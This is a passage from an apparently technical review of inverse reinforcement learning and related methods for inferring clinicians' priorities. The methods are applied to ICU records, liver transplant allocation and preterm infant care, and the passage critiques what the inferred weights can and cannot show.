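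The algorithm has two phases. The first sets every z to zero and infers one reward for all patients, as ordinary IRL would. The second freezes that reward and fits the z's, with one penalty on their size and another that keeps the policy for z = 0 close to the policy from the first phase. The freeze is meant to ensure that the perturbation accounts only for decisions that the recorded measurements could not explain.

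The blood pressure example can be worked out by hand if each decision is a single step and doctors follow the softmax rule. In the first phase, a 75 to 25 split gives B an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1, for every patient. Suppose the second phase must make each recorded decision 95% probable, which requires an advantage of ln 19, or about 2.9. For patients who received B, the second-phase reward must add 1.8 in favour of B. For those who received A, it must add 4.0 in favour of A, because it also has to cancel the original 1.1. The average size of this added reward is 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 4.0, or about 2.4. If the dataset had included blood pressure, the first phase would have explained every decision and the average could have been close to zero.

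### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method in three settings, including navigation tasks and a cancer simulator. In the navigation tasks, a simulated expert crosses a square and turns left or right depending on information that the learner can't see. In one task the expert makes a single turn. In another it makes two turns that depend on the same hidden fact, and in the third it makes two turns that depend on separate hidden facts. The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour, with a decision about chemotherapy each month for 30 months, and the researchers hid some of its measurements from the learner.

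The hospital data came from 1,684 MIMIC-IV stays of adults whose mean arterial pressure fell to 65 mm Hg or below. Every hour, doctors could give a vasopressor, a fluid bolus, both or neither. The table shows how many decisions the policies matched. For navigation, it counts only decisions in the areas where the hidden information mattered.

| Setting | What the learner saw | Ordinary IRL | With perturbation | Size |
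|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
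| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are encouraging. The perturbation was about the same size for both tasks with one hidden fact and more than twice as large for the task with two. When the researchers plotted the z's, the journeys separated into two groups in the first two tasks and four in the third, matching the hidden facts. In the cancer simulator, the perturbation grew as the researchers hid more, and it was largest near the months when ordinary IRL made most of its errors.

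In intensive care, giving the learner all the measurements reduced the size by 59%, from 13.66 to 5.63. Adding only measurements that predict treatment poorly hardly changed it. This is useful because a hospital could otherwise make its records look more complete by adding irrelevant columns.

The rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 89.4% is much less informative. With 30 points and four possible actions, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers but only about 59 recorded decisions on average. The penalty limits how freely the method can adjust these numbers, but the method is still tested on the same decisions it was fitted to. With the perturbation, accuracy was slightly higher when the learner had only the time as input than when it had every input. Benac and colleagues compare their 90% with the 50% to 60% that earlier methods reached on the same task, but those methods did not adjust separately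 for each patient.

### The same number for errors and for gaps

The 5.63 is an amount of reward, not a count of missing measurements. It depends on the number of points, the number of treatments and the setting for how random the doctors' choices are, so it is useful for comparing versions of one dataset but not for comparing hospital data with data from a cancer simulator.

The method also doesn't identify what is missing. A perturbation that favours withholding vasopressors could reflect a patient's refusal, a bedside examination, a shortage of nurses or a doctor's habit. The method can't distinguish between these because it relies only on the decisions, which all of them would change in the same way. Benac and colleagues say they can't recover the missing information, and they offer the perturbation's size as an estimate of how much there might be if the doctors were close to optimal.

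The method also does not test that condition. In the example of Treatments A and B, suppose instead that blood pressure is irrelevant, B is always better, and doctors give A to a random quarter of patients by mistake. With one decision per patient, these records would be identical to the earlier ones, so the perturbation would again have a size of 2.4. Bovenzi and colleagues' procedure would also give the same result in both cases, and would count the patients who received A as badly treated. Each analysis fits the data well under its own assumption.

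Longer stays can help distinguish careless mistakes from missing information. If a hidden fact about the patient explains the choice of A, the patient should keep getting A whenever the same measurements recur. Careless mistakes should be scattered, with A and B alternating in the same patient. Because each z stays fixed throughout a stay, it can explain the consistent pattern more easily than the scattered one. But a doctor with a mistaken belief would also choose consistently, and one doctor may look after a patient for days. The measurements also include the time, so a perturbation can favour A in one hour and B in the next.

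Benac and colleagues simulated only competent experts, with information missing from the records, so the tests show that the method works when its assumption is true. A test in which the records are complete and the expert makes mistakes would be easy to add. If the perturbation were just as large in that test, an analyst could not interpret a perturbation of 5.63 as evidence of missing information without some other reason to trust the doctors.

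A weak reward model could also inflate the number of unexplained decisions. Ordinary IRL matched only 63.2% of the intensive care decisions, and an imitation model might have matched more from the same measurements. Any extra matches would be decisions that the first phase failed to explain even though the records could.

### Preferences learned from discharge summaries

Using more of the record can reduce the problem, as Tan and colleagues did when they learned a reward from a language model's 1-to-5 ratings of discharge summaries. Unlike IRL, their method doesn't require doctors to have chosen well, because the reward comes from comparing how patients fared.

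The data covered 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. Training compares patients in pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose ratings differ more and to pairs whose summaries contain more information about how doctors managed the sepsis. Three clinicians also rated 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with the clinicians was 0.91, compared with 0.92 among the clinicians.

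The learned reward correlated more strongly with days free of organ support, a measure of recovery, than a reward based only on survival did (0.48 compared with 0.38). When the researchers shuffled the ratings among patients, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.06), so the ratings contain information about recovery. The main patterns also held, though more weakly, for 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

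A discharge summary, though, is written too late to be a good basis for judging individual decisions. Its writer knows whether the patient recovered and may belong to the team whose decisions are in question. The rating also covers the whole stay, and a patient who arrives with advanced cancer and failing organs may get a 2 however good the care was. The reward itself takes only the usual measurements and doses as inputs, so if a doctor held back a drug because of something in the notes, the model still can't take that reason into account.

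Tan and colleagues also found that patients did worse when their doctors departed further from the policy trained on this reward, though they make no causal claim. This may be because sicker patients get more treatment, rather than because the doctors made mistakes. If the policy seldom recommends high doses, the patients whose treatment differed most from it will be those who received high doses. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but this doesn't account for those who deteriorated later.

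### Weighting the decisions that matter most

In his dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Md Mirajul Islam tries to find the important decisions within each stay. His method, critical contrast hierarchical apprenticeship learning (CCHAL), multiplies two weights for every decision.

The *credit* weight divides a rating of the whole stay among its decisions, so that similar treatments in similar conditions get similar credit. The *criticality* weight measures how differently doctors acted in successful and failed stays. For each moment, the method finds the 15 most similar moments in stays that avoided septic shock and the 15 most similar in stays that ended in it, among patients with a similar risk at the start. If doctors treated the patient at 12 of the 15 moments in the first group and 5 in the second, the weight is about 0.13 on a scale from 0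 to 1. If they did so at 12 moments in each group, the weight is 0. The method then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

Islam tested CCHAL on records from MIMIC-III, the Mayo Clinic and Christiana Care, a US health system. Islam mainly compared it with THEMES, an earlier method that also allows doctors' goals to change during a stay. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and give less credit than accuracy does for always predicting the more common choice.

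| Data | THEMES | CCHAL | CCHAL without criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care | 0.668 | 0.675 | 0.629 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.869 |

The improvement over THEMES is small or absent. Removing the criticality weight lowers the score a lot, which Islam takes as a sign that the weight is essential. But without the weight, the method does worse than THEMES, which has no criticality weight either, so some other difference between the methods must account for part of the drop.

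Instead of pruning the poorer stays, an earlier chapter of the dissertation keeps them and gives them less weight. On MIMIC-III, this method scored 0.87, compared with 0.85 for a weighted version trained only on the better stays, a difference well within the variation between runs. At Christiana Care, keeping the poorer stays did worse, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.72.

A high criticality weight doesn't show whether a clinician made a mistake or acted on information missing from the records. Suppose two patients have the same recorded vital signs, but one looks grey and confused. The doctor treats that patient more aggressively, and the patient goes into shock anyway. Across many such cases, successful and failed stays will have different treatments for the same measurements, so the method will mark those moments as critical. The weight may therefore be highest where the most relevant information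 is missing from the records.

The definition of failure adds to the difficulty. A stay with a matching diagnosis code counted as septic shock, and therefore as a failure, if the patient had persistent low blood pressure or received any vasopressor. A doctor who gave a vasopressor early as a precaution could make such a stay count as a failure by that decision alone.

Islam describes a Christiana Care patient whom doctors first treated 486 minutes after arrival, while CCHAL recommended treatment at 65 minutes. The vital signs were already abnormal, so the doctors may have missed a warning, but they may also have examined the patient and had a good reason to wait. About 80% of the dataset's measurements were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with the last known value or an average. Islam rightly says that the doctors' decisions are a reference and not a perfect standard, but the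 example doesn't show that earlier treatment would have helped.

### Evidence that could separate the two

Clinicians could review the full charts of the decisions that an algorithm marks as unusual, as in the studies of alerts. They should see each chart only up to the moment of the decision, so that the outcome doesn't influence them, and the sample should include ordinary decisions without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers criticised both kinds equally often, the algorithm would not be finding mistakes. When reviewers approve an unusual decision, they can name the fact that justified it, and analysts can add that fact to the data.

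The comments doctors write when they make a decision are another source of evidence. *Why do users override alerts?* analyses 3,919 comments that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center left in response to eight kinds of computer alert. A comment such as "patient declined" would settle many cases that neither pruning nor perturbation can. Busy staff may write very little, and the reason a mistaken doctor gives will also be mistaken. But a reason written down before the outcome is much better evidence than one an analyst infers years later.

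Analysts could also take facts such as limits on treatment or signs of fluid in the lungs from notes written before each decision, then run minimum-perturbation IRL with and without those facts. If adding them shrinks the perturbation sharply, missing information probably explains many of the unexplained decisions. If the perturbation stays the same after several plausible additions, error or differences between doctors become more likely.

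It also helps if a rota assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, because each doctor then sees a similar mix of recorded and unrecorded conditions. Differences between patients then can't explain why one doctor withholds vasopressors twice as often as colleagues, though that doctor may still have different priorities or notice more at the bedside. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which records can show that decision-makers, including doctors, make systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test for such mistakes. An analyst would need to check those conditions for a particular hospital before calling an unusual decision an error.

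## Liver transplants: how the priorities of a system and its centres changed

A decision may look unusual only because it was made under older rules. Until early 2002, a patient in the United States could get a donor liver ahead of someone sicker by having waited longer, so a routine decision from 2001 can look like a mistake by the standards of 2003. Because CIRL's weights are fixed, fitting it to decisions from both periods would produce an average that describes neither system. Researchers from the group behind CIRL later developed two methods that let the weights change. They applied both to liver transplants, where the results can be partly checked against the known dates of reforms.

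### Two decisions for every liver

*Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* (Qin, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes the two decisions in allocating a liver. Agreed criteria determine which patient gets the first offer. That patient's clinician, in principle together with the patient, then accepts or declines. If the liver is declined, the offer passes to the next patient on the list.

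Refusals of donor livers are common. According to a review, *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, US centres accepted 8,882 of 23,740 livers (37%) for the first-ranked candidate. The Hospitalist's *Liver Candidates Decline Many Organ Offers* reports that 84% of candidates who died or left the list without a transplant had declined at least one liver. Most had declined several, and those livers went to lower-priority patients.

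The ranking changed on 27 February 2002, when the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score came into use. The old system relied on waiting time and on a severity score with subjective elements, which Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, describe as open to manipulation. MELD runs from 6 to 40 and estimates the risk of death within 90 days without a transplant. It uses three blood tests:

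MELD = 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + a constant

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears. Doubling a patient's INR adds 7.8 points, doubling creatinine adds 6.6, and doubling bilirubin adds 2.6.

The score works badly for liver cancer, which can be dangerous while the blood tests are still fairly normal. Patients with liver cancer therefore get *exception points* that raise their priority. Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann (2020), in *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time*, report that these patients make up 20% to 25% of transplant recipients. *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant* notes that some studies found the points gave these patients too much priority. In October 2015, a new policy capped the points at 34 and delayed them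 by six months.

### Inferring beliefs that change

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studies who received each liver. A *contextual bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, learns from the results, and cannot influence which options come next. This description fits organ allocation fairly well, because allocating one liver hardly affects which liver arrives next. Treating allocation as a contextual bandit also removes the need to assume a discount factor.

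In their model, the decision-maker doesn't know the right weights and has a belief about them, which consists of a best estimate and a degree of uncertainty. Each time a liver arrives, four things happen:

1. The decision-maker sees a list of features for each candidate, such as age, INR and blood-group mismatch.
2. They draw a set of weights at random from their current belief.
3. They choose a candidate by the softmax rule, so candidates with a higher weighted sum of features are more likely to get the liver.
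4. They experience a reward that depends on the true weights and some noise, and update their belief.

With a single feature x, a belief with mean μ and variance V, and a reward r with noise variance σ², the update is

new mean = (μ/V + r × x/σ²) / (1/V + x²/σ²)

Suppose the decision-maker's estimate of a weight is 0.2, both variances are 0.01, and a transplant with x = 1 gives a reward of 0.6. The estimate rises to 0.4 and V halves to 0.005. A second reward of 0.6 raises the estimate only to 0.47, because the decision-maker is now more certain.

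The analyst sees only the candidates' features and the choices, so the method infers the rest. It starts with a guess at the true weights and the initial belief. It then samples rewards the decision-maker might have experienced and weights they might have used, favouring those that make the recorded choices likely. It adjusts the guess to fit these samples better, then repeats both steps.

Hüyük and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't assume any particular way of learning, and they used it for the real data. This version treats the belief as a random walk, in which small changes between consecutive decisions are more likely than large ones. With their published settings, each weight would typically move by about 0.07 over 100 decisions.

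They tested both versions on simulated decision-makers who allocated 500 livers, with features taken from real patients. The table shows some of the errors in the estimated beliefs. The first two methods are ordinary Bayesian IRL, fitted either once to all the data or separately to each of five periods.

| Simulated decision-maker | Fixed weights | Five periods | Bayesian learner | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
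| Never changes | 0.252 | 0.294 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns by the update above | 0.206 | 0.369 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Changes abruptly halfway | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Changes steadily | 0.165 | 0.289 | 0.153 | 0.134 |

Dividing the data into periods did worse than ignoring change, because each period had only 100 decisions. The random walk did better because each of its estimates also drew on decisions made shortly before and after. Its benefit over fixed weights was large for the abrupt change and modest for the steady one.

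In another simulation, clinicians followed waiting time, switched to MELD for the middle third of 2,500 decisions, and then switched back. Fixed weights had an error of 1.158, and the random walk had an error of 0.308. A simpler method, which finds the best places to divide the data and fits each part separately, did about as well, with an error of 0.310. It may be enough when there are a few sudden reforms and plenty of data.

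An analyst who wants only the current priorities could also drop the older records, as *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* does to imitate a decision-maker who is still learning. Dropping too few records leaves outdated behaviour in the data, while dropping too many makes the estimates noisy.

### What changed in liver allocation

The real data covered patients registered from 1995 to 2020 and came from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US allocation rules. Of 308,912 patients, 31,059 were adults who had received a liver from an adult donor and had complete records. Hüyük and colleagues sampled 2,500 of these transplants and compared each recipient with two other patients who were on the waiting list when the liver arrived. They measured a feature's importance as the size of its weight divided by the total size of all eight weights.

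| Period | Change in policy or practice | Estimated importance |
|---|---|---|
| From 2002 | MELD replaces the old ranking | INR and creatinine, the least important features in 2000, rise |
| Late 2000s | Exception points become more common | INR and creatinine fall |
| From 2015 | Cap and delay on liver cancer points | INR and creatinine rise again |

The weights on INR and creatinine were also positive, as MELD requires. Bilirubin fits less well, because MELD had included it since 2002 but its importance did not rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its effect was hard to see at first because it has the smallest coefficient in the score. This explains only part of the delay, because bilirubin varies more widely than INR. A twentyfold rise in bilirubin, which is possible in severe liver disease, adds 11 points, about as many as a 2.7-fold rise in INR.

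A feature's importance is its share of the total weight, so it can change even when the feature's own weight doesn't. If INR has a weight of 0.3 and the other seven features' weights add up to 0.7, its importance is 30%. If the weight on age then grows by 0.5, the importance of INR drops to 20%, although a difference in INR affects the choice as much as before.

For most of this period, a liver usually went first to patients near the donor, but location was not among the eight features. A very sick comparison patient a thousand miles away may have lost out because of distance, which would lower the estimated weight on sickness. The *Liver Timeline* from HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplantation, lists reforms in 2005 and 2013 that offered livers to urgent patients over wider areas. These reforms could raise the estimated weights on INR and creatinine even if the ranking of patients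 within each area stayed the same.

These weights also differ from CIRL's because they apply to the patient's condition before the decision, while CIRL's apply to the predicted outcomes of each option. A positive weight on INR means that patients whose blood clots slowly are more likely to get a liver, not that clinicians want slow clotting. The analysis used no outcomes, even though survival data were available. Hüyük and colleagues explain that real allocation scores depend on measurements taken before the decision, and that using survival would have required strong assumptions about how each death or recovery changes beliefs.

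This avoids the errors of an outcome model, but it makes the word "belief" misleading for the liver results. The weights on INR and creatinine probably rose after 2002 because a new rule required it, and the random-walk version can't distinguish this from learning from experience.

### What a centre learns from its results

*Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) studies the second decision, whether a centre accepts a liver for a particular patient. Its method does use outcomes, but in almost the opposite way to CIRL. CIRL takes doctors' beliefs about treatments as given and infers their goals, whereas inverse online learning assumes that the centre always wants the best outcome, here the longest survival, and infers how much benefit it expected from accepting.

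The method has three parts. A neural network maintains a summary of the centre's experience, called its *memory*, and updates it after every decision with the patient's details, the choice and the survival time. A second network turns the memory into a weight for each feature of the patient and the liver. The weighted sum of the features is the *perceived benefit* of accepting, τ, and the probability of accepting is

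1 / (1 + e^(−α(τ − β)))

β is the benefit at which the centre is undecided, and α sets how sharply its choices change around that point. With α = 4 and β = 0.2, the centre accepts half of the livers with a perceived benefit of 0.2 and 77% of those with 0.5. The memory does not include the current patient, so the network has to learn a general rule for weighing features. That rule need not be sensible, and the memory can reproduce a centre's overreaction to a recent death.

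Chan and colleagues estimated the weights at two-year intervals for one large US centre. MELD was the main consideration when it was introduced, but its weight then declined and the policy stabilised. The method also showed that if a patient did badly after the centre had refused a liver, the centre became less likely to refuse the next one.

They explain the decline by saying that clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single score and sometimes refused livers for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. They cite a finding that 84% of patients who died waiting had MELD scores of at least 15 and had declined an offer. This is weak support because the study they cite, *An Examination of Liver Offers to Candidates on the Liver Transplant Wait-List* (Lai, Feng and Roberts, 2012), excluded everyone with a final score below 15. The 84% is also a single figure for a study of offers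 from 2005 to 2010, so it can't show whether the influence of MELD was falling.

A centre may refuse a liver in the hope of a better one without having changed its priorities. Suppose accepting today's liver gives a very sick patient an 80% chance of surviving the year, and a better liver would give 90% if it came in time. If the chance of it coming in time is 70%, waiting gives the patient a 63% chance of survival, so the centre should accept today's liver. If wider sharing raises the chance of a better liver coming in time to 95%, waiting gives about 86%, and the centre should refuse. The centre's goal is the same in both cases, but the weight on MELD would fall because patients with high MELD scores are the most likely to get another offer.

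The two studies' results for MELD need not conflict, because the score has already been used to rank patients before a centre receives an offer. If most offers go to patients with scores between 28 and 32, the centre's decisions will depend mainly on other things, such as the quality of the liver. Qin and colleagues, who fitted separate weights for different kinds of patient, still found that a higher score made acceptance more likely at the centre they examined.

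The data also include information that a centre may not have had when it decided. The variables include the time between removing the liver from the donor and transplanting it, which a centre can only estimate at that point. Before the next decision, the memory also receives the patient's full survival time, which the centre may not learn for years. Chan and colleagues answer that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision, which is reasonable only for early deaths.

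They tested how well the method predicted decisions at a second centre by measuring how often a model ranked an accepted offer above a refused one. *POETREE* used the same measure for antibiotics.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Adapted CIRL | 0.553 |
| Linear imitation, fixed weights | 0.798 |
| Neural-network imitation | 0.803 |
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 |

The improvement over fixed linear weights is small and may not come entirely from changing priorities. The memory also contains the centre's recent decisions, which could help predict the next one if, for example, the centre refuses more livers while its intensive care unit is full.

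CIRL's low score is little evidence about the quality of its usual explanations. The adapted version estimated which choice would lead to longer survival and predicted that the centre would make that choice. Because survival was the only outcome, there was no trade-off to infer. The failure suggests either that the centre had other goals or that the survival estimates were wrong. Chan and colleagues attribute it to unrealistic causal assumptions, which seems likely because clinicians refuse livers partly for reasons missing from the data.

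### Whose priorities the weights describe

In the United States, a committee writes the rules for ranking liver transplant candidates, review boards grant exception points, and centres accept or refuse the livers they are offered. Centres took only 37% of livers for the first-ranked candidate, so the weights in the allocation study reflect both the written rules and thousands of refusals. Since analysts can read the rules directly, the weights are more useful for checking whether practice followed them. If it did not, the weights can't show who was responsible.

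A transplant centre is a more natural decision-maker. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* notes that centres often refuse kidneys because of a centre-wide practice, without assessing what the organ would do for the individual patient. They can also refuse without telling the patient. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* found that centres willing to accept one kind of risky kidney were in some cases much more willing to accept another. This consistency gives some reason to speak of a centre's attitude to risk, at least for kidneys.

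But a centre's weights can change even if none of its surgeons change their priorities. Suppose one surgeon gives MELD a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2. If the first handles three-quarters of the offers and the second handles the rest, the centre's average weight is 0.5. If they later swap shares, the average falls to 0.3. Chan and colleagues say that they modelled centres because the data did not identify individual doctors, and that the method would work equally well for individuals.

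The supply of organs can have a similar effect. Suppose a centre accepts livers from young donors for every patient, but accepts livers from older donors only for patients well enough to cope with a weaker organ. If older donors become more common, the centre will refuse more livers for its sickest patients even though its policy hasn't changed. A linear model uses the same weight for MELD whatever the donor's age, so that weight will fall.

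Centres also influence one another. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) points out that when a lung reaches a patient far down the list, that patient should infer that those ahead who provisionally accepted it later turned it down. A centre may therefore refuse an organ because other centres' refusals suggest a defect. A model that leaves out those refusals will attribute the decision to the centre's own priorities.

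### How much the reform dates prove

The estimated weights match the reforms of 2002 and 2015, which is encouraging because the algorithm did not have their dates. But the 2002 reform was an easy test. It made INR and creatinine part of the ranking, so comparing recipients' average test results before and after 2002 would probably have revealed the change without any inferred weights.

Hüyük and colleagues warn that analysts should know the relevant dates beforehand and not search for explanations of whatever trends appear. US liver policy has many such dates. HRSA's timeline, which includes consultations and recommendations as well as new rules, has an entry in 11 of the 19 years from 1999 to 2017. Of the 19 years, only 2007 and 2008 are more than a year from an entry. A turning point chosen at random would therefore probably fall close to a reform.

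The researchers could also have tested the weights on new decisions. They argue that this is impossible with real data because leaving out decisions would distort the estimated beliefs. That concern is fair if the decision-maker learns from each decision, but the random-walk version doesn't assume this. They had also already left out more than 28,000 of the 31,059 transplants. Predicting who received some of those livers would have shown whether changing weights describe allocation better than fixed ones.

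Later reforms allow more demanding tests of the method. In 2016, OPTN added the level of sodium in the blood to the urgency calculation. If the method works, the weight on sodium should rise soon afterwards, while the weights on features the reform didn't change, such as the difference in body weight between donor and patient, should change little. On 4 February 2020, a new policy removed local areas and regions from liver allocation (OPTN, 2021), so an analysis that included them should find that they suddenly mattered less. An analyst could write down both predictions before looking at the results. Even if both came true, they would show only that the method detects changes in rules, because a gradual change in what clinicians value has no official date to check against.

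## Whether hospitals that treat differently hold different values

Comparing hospitals over the same period reduces the problem of changing national rules, but a difference in treatment can still have many causes. Bica and colleagues suggest that reward functions can reveal how aggressively different practitioners treat a disease, and they cite a study of extremely premature babies that found very large differences between hospitals. The researchers in that study could not tell whether values explained the differences.

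### Infants born near the limit of survival

In *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2015), Rysavy, Li and colleagues studied 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks of pregnancy at 24 US hospitals between 2006 and 2011. They counted an infant as actively treated if staff gave any potentially lifesaving care after birth, such as help with breathing or chest compressions. The alternative was comfort care, and all 658 infants who were not actively treated died within a day. The researchers assessed the survivors about a year and a half to two years after their due dates.

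| Week of birth | Infants actively treated | Range for the middle half of hospitals | Treated infants who survived | Treated infants who survived without severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 7.7% to 100% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 52.5% to 96.5% | 33.3% | 25.2% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 95.2% to 100% | 56.6% | 46.1% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 100% | 72.3% | 61.4% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 100% | 81.6% | 75.7% |

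Four hospitals treated no infants born at 22 weeks, while five treated every infant born from 22 to 26 weeks. Rysavy and colleagues adjusted for birth weight, sex, the infant's condition one minute after birth and several characteristics of the mother. They attributed 71% of the remaining variation in treatment at 22 weeks to the hospital, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 88%. Under the usual formula for such models, an infant with an even chance of treatment at an average hospital would have a 94% chance at a hospital whose tendency to treat was one standard deviation above average, and a 6% chance at a hospital one standard deviation below.

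### The case for values

The best evidence for a difference in values is that hospitals disagreed only where the right decision is debatable. Almost all of them treated infants born at 25 weeks, so they had the equipment and staff to resuscitate a very small baby. France has a similar pattern. According to *Intensity of perinatal care for extremely preterm babies and outcomes*, hospitals there agree on giving active care from 27 weeks but differ considerably at 24 and 25 weeks.

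Different values would produce this pattern. For simplicity, suppose each hospital values survival without severe impairment at 1 and every other outcome at 0, then subtracts the burden of intensive care on the infant. At 22 weeks, treatment has an expected benefit of 0.154, so a hospital that puts the burden at 0.10 will treat and one that puts it at 0.20 will not. At 25 weeks, the expected benefit is 0.614 and both will treat. IRL would correctly infer that the second hospital gives the burden of treatment twice as much weight.

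### Other explanations for the same pattern

The pattern also fits two hospitals that share the lower cost of 0.10 but have different beliefs about the chance that treatment succeeds. Among all infants born at 22 weeks, treated or not, only 3.4% survived without severe impairment. Staff who took this figure as the chance of success would expect a benefit of 0.034 and choose comfort care. Rysavy and colleagues warn that such statistics can lead to a "self-fulfilling" prognosis, because a hospital that rarely treats these infants will see few of them survive.

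Skill and resources also matter. Among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks, risk-adjusted survival still ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%. *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants*, a review, reports that in an updated US prediction model the hospital of birth contributed as much as the length of pregnancy to the estimate of survival. The review also reports survival of 50% to 70% at 22 weeks in single centres that consistently take an active approach. A doctor at one of those centres has a much better reason to treat than a doctor with the same values at a hospital where few such infants survive.

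Patient mix is hard to rule out, even with statistical adjustment. Among infants born at 22 weeks, 27.8% of those treated had mothers who received steroids before the birth, compared with 4.7% of those untreated. Steroids improve the infant's chances, so it makes sense to adjust for them. But doctors may also give steroids because they already plan to treat the baby. Adjusting for steroids would then remove part of the difference between hospitals that the study is meant to measure. *Intensity of perinatal care, extreme prematurity and sensorimotor outcome at 2 years* notes that this kind of selection happens before birth as well as in the delivery room.

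Local rules could produce sharp differences in treatment without any doctor making a value judgement. Treatment was significantly more common in the last two days of the 22nd and 23rd weeks than earlier in the same week. Rysavy and colleagues suggest that doctors and families may round up the length of the pregnancy, although most estimates have a margin of error of at least five days. *Center-specific variation in outcomes for extremely premature, extremely low birth weight neonates* includes state policies and regulations among the possible causes of differences between centers. But treatment can also vary without conflicting official guidelines. In New South Wales, which had no current statewide guideline, *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* found that active treatment at 22 to 25 weeks ranged from 54.9% to 83.5% between health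 districts.

Finally, differences in treatment may reflect the families' values. US professional bodies recommend that clinicians and parents decide case by case, taking the parents' preferences into account. If one hospital serves more families who want everything possible done, it will treat more infants even if its staff have the same values as staff elsewhere.

Rysavy and colleagues say they could not separate family preferences from hospital culture or policy. They also could not tell whether hospitals disagreed about the likely outcomes or about how to weigh survival against the risk of impairment. They had no information on how or when the decisions were made.

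### Equal values that look different

CIRL is meant to help by comparing each decision with its predicted outcomes, but this works only if the predictions are right for each hospital. Suppose two cancer hospitals give the tumour and side effects equal weights of −0.5. Treatment lowers the tumour score by 0.20 at both. It raises the side-effect score by 0.10 at the first hospital and by 0.30 at the second, which has fewer nurses to adjust doses and manage nausea.

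At the first hospital, treatment improves the reward by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so its doctors usually treat. At the second, treatment lowers the reward by 0.05, so its doctors usually wait. An analyst who pools the records and applies the average side effect of 0.20 to both hospitals will think that treatment does as much harm as good at both. Doctors at the first hospital will then seem to care more about the tumour, and doctors at the second more about side effects.

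We can use the softmax rule to calculate the size of the mistake in the inferred weights. If the randomness λ is 0.05 and the analyst knows this, the first hospital treats 73% of these patients and the second treats 27%.

| Hospital | True weights (tumour, side effects) | Inferred with the average side effect | Inferred with each hospital's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.50 |
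| Second | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.38, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The pooled estimate might be lower than 0.20 because most treated patients come from the first hospital. If both hospitals see equal numbers of patients, the average side effect among those treated is about 0.15, and the estimated tumour weight is 0.58 for the first hospital and 0.29 for the second. The result is more distorted for the hospital that treats less often because it contributes less to the prediction.

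The same problem can hide a real difference in values. If the weights are 0.40 and 0.60 at the first hospital and 0.64 and 0.36 at the second, treatment improves the reward by 0.02 at both. The two hospitals would then treat equally often, although the second cares much more about the tumour.

### Separating skill from preference

In the cancer example, skill changes how treatment affects the patient, but it can also change how well a doctor identifies who needs treatment. Economists have tried to separate this diagnostic skill from preferences, often by assuming that doctors differ in only one of the two. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), for example, divides variation in the use of scans into differences in how much patients benefit and differences in doctors' tendency to test a given patient.

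Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, let doctors differ in both skill and preferences. They studied how 3,199 radiologists diagnosed pneumonia from about 4.7 million chest X-rays taken in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so radiologists at the same hospital saw nearly comparable patients at similar times. They counted a case as missed if the patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia but received one within the next ten days.

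If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases, because each additional diagnosis could prevent at most one miss and would never cause one. But in the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more, which can't happen if they differ only in caution.

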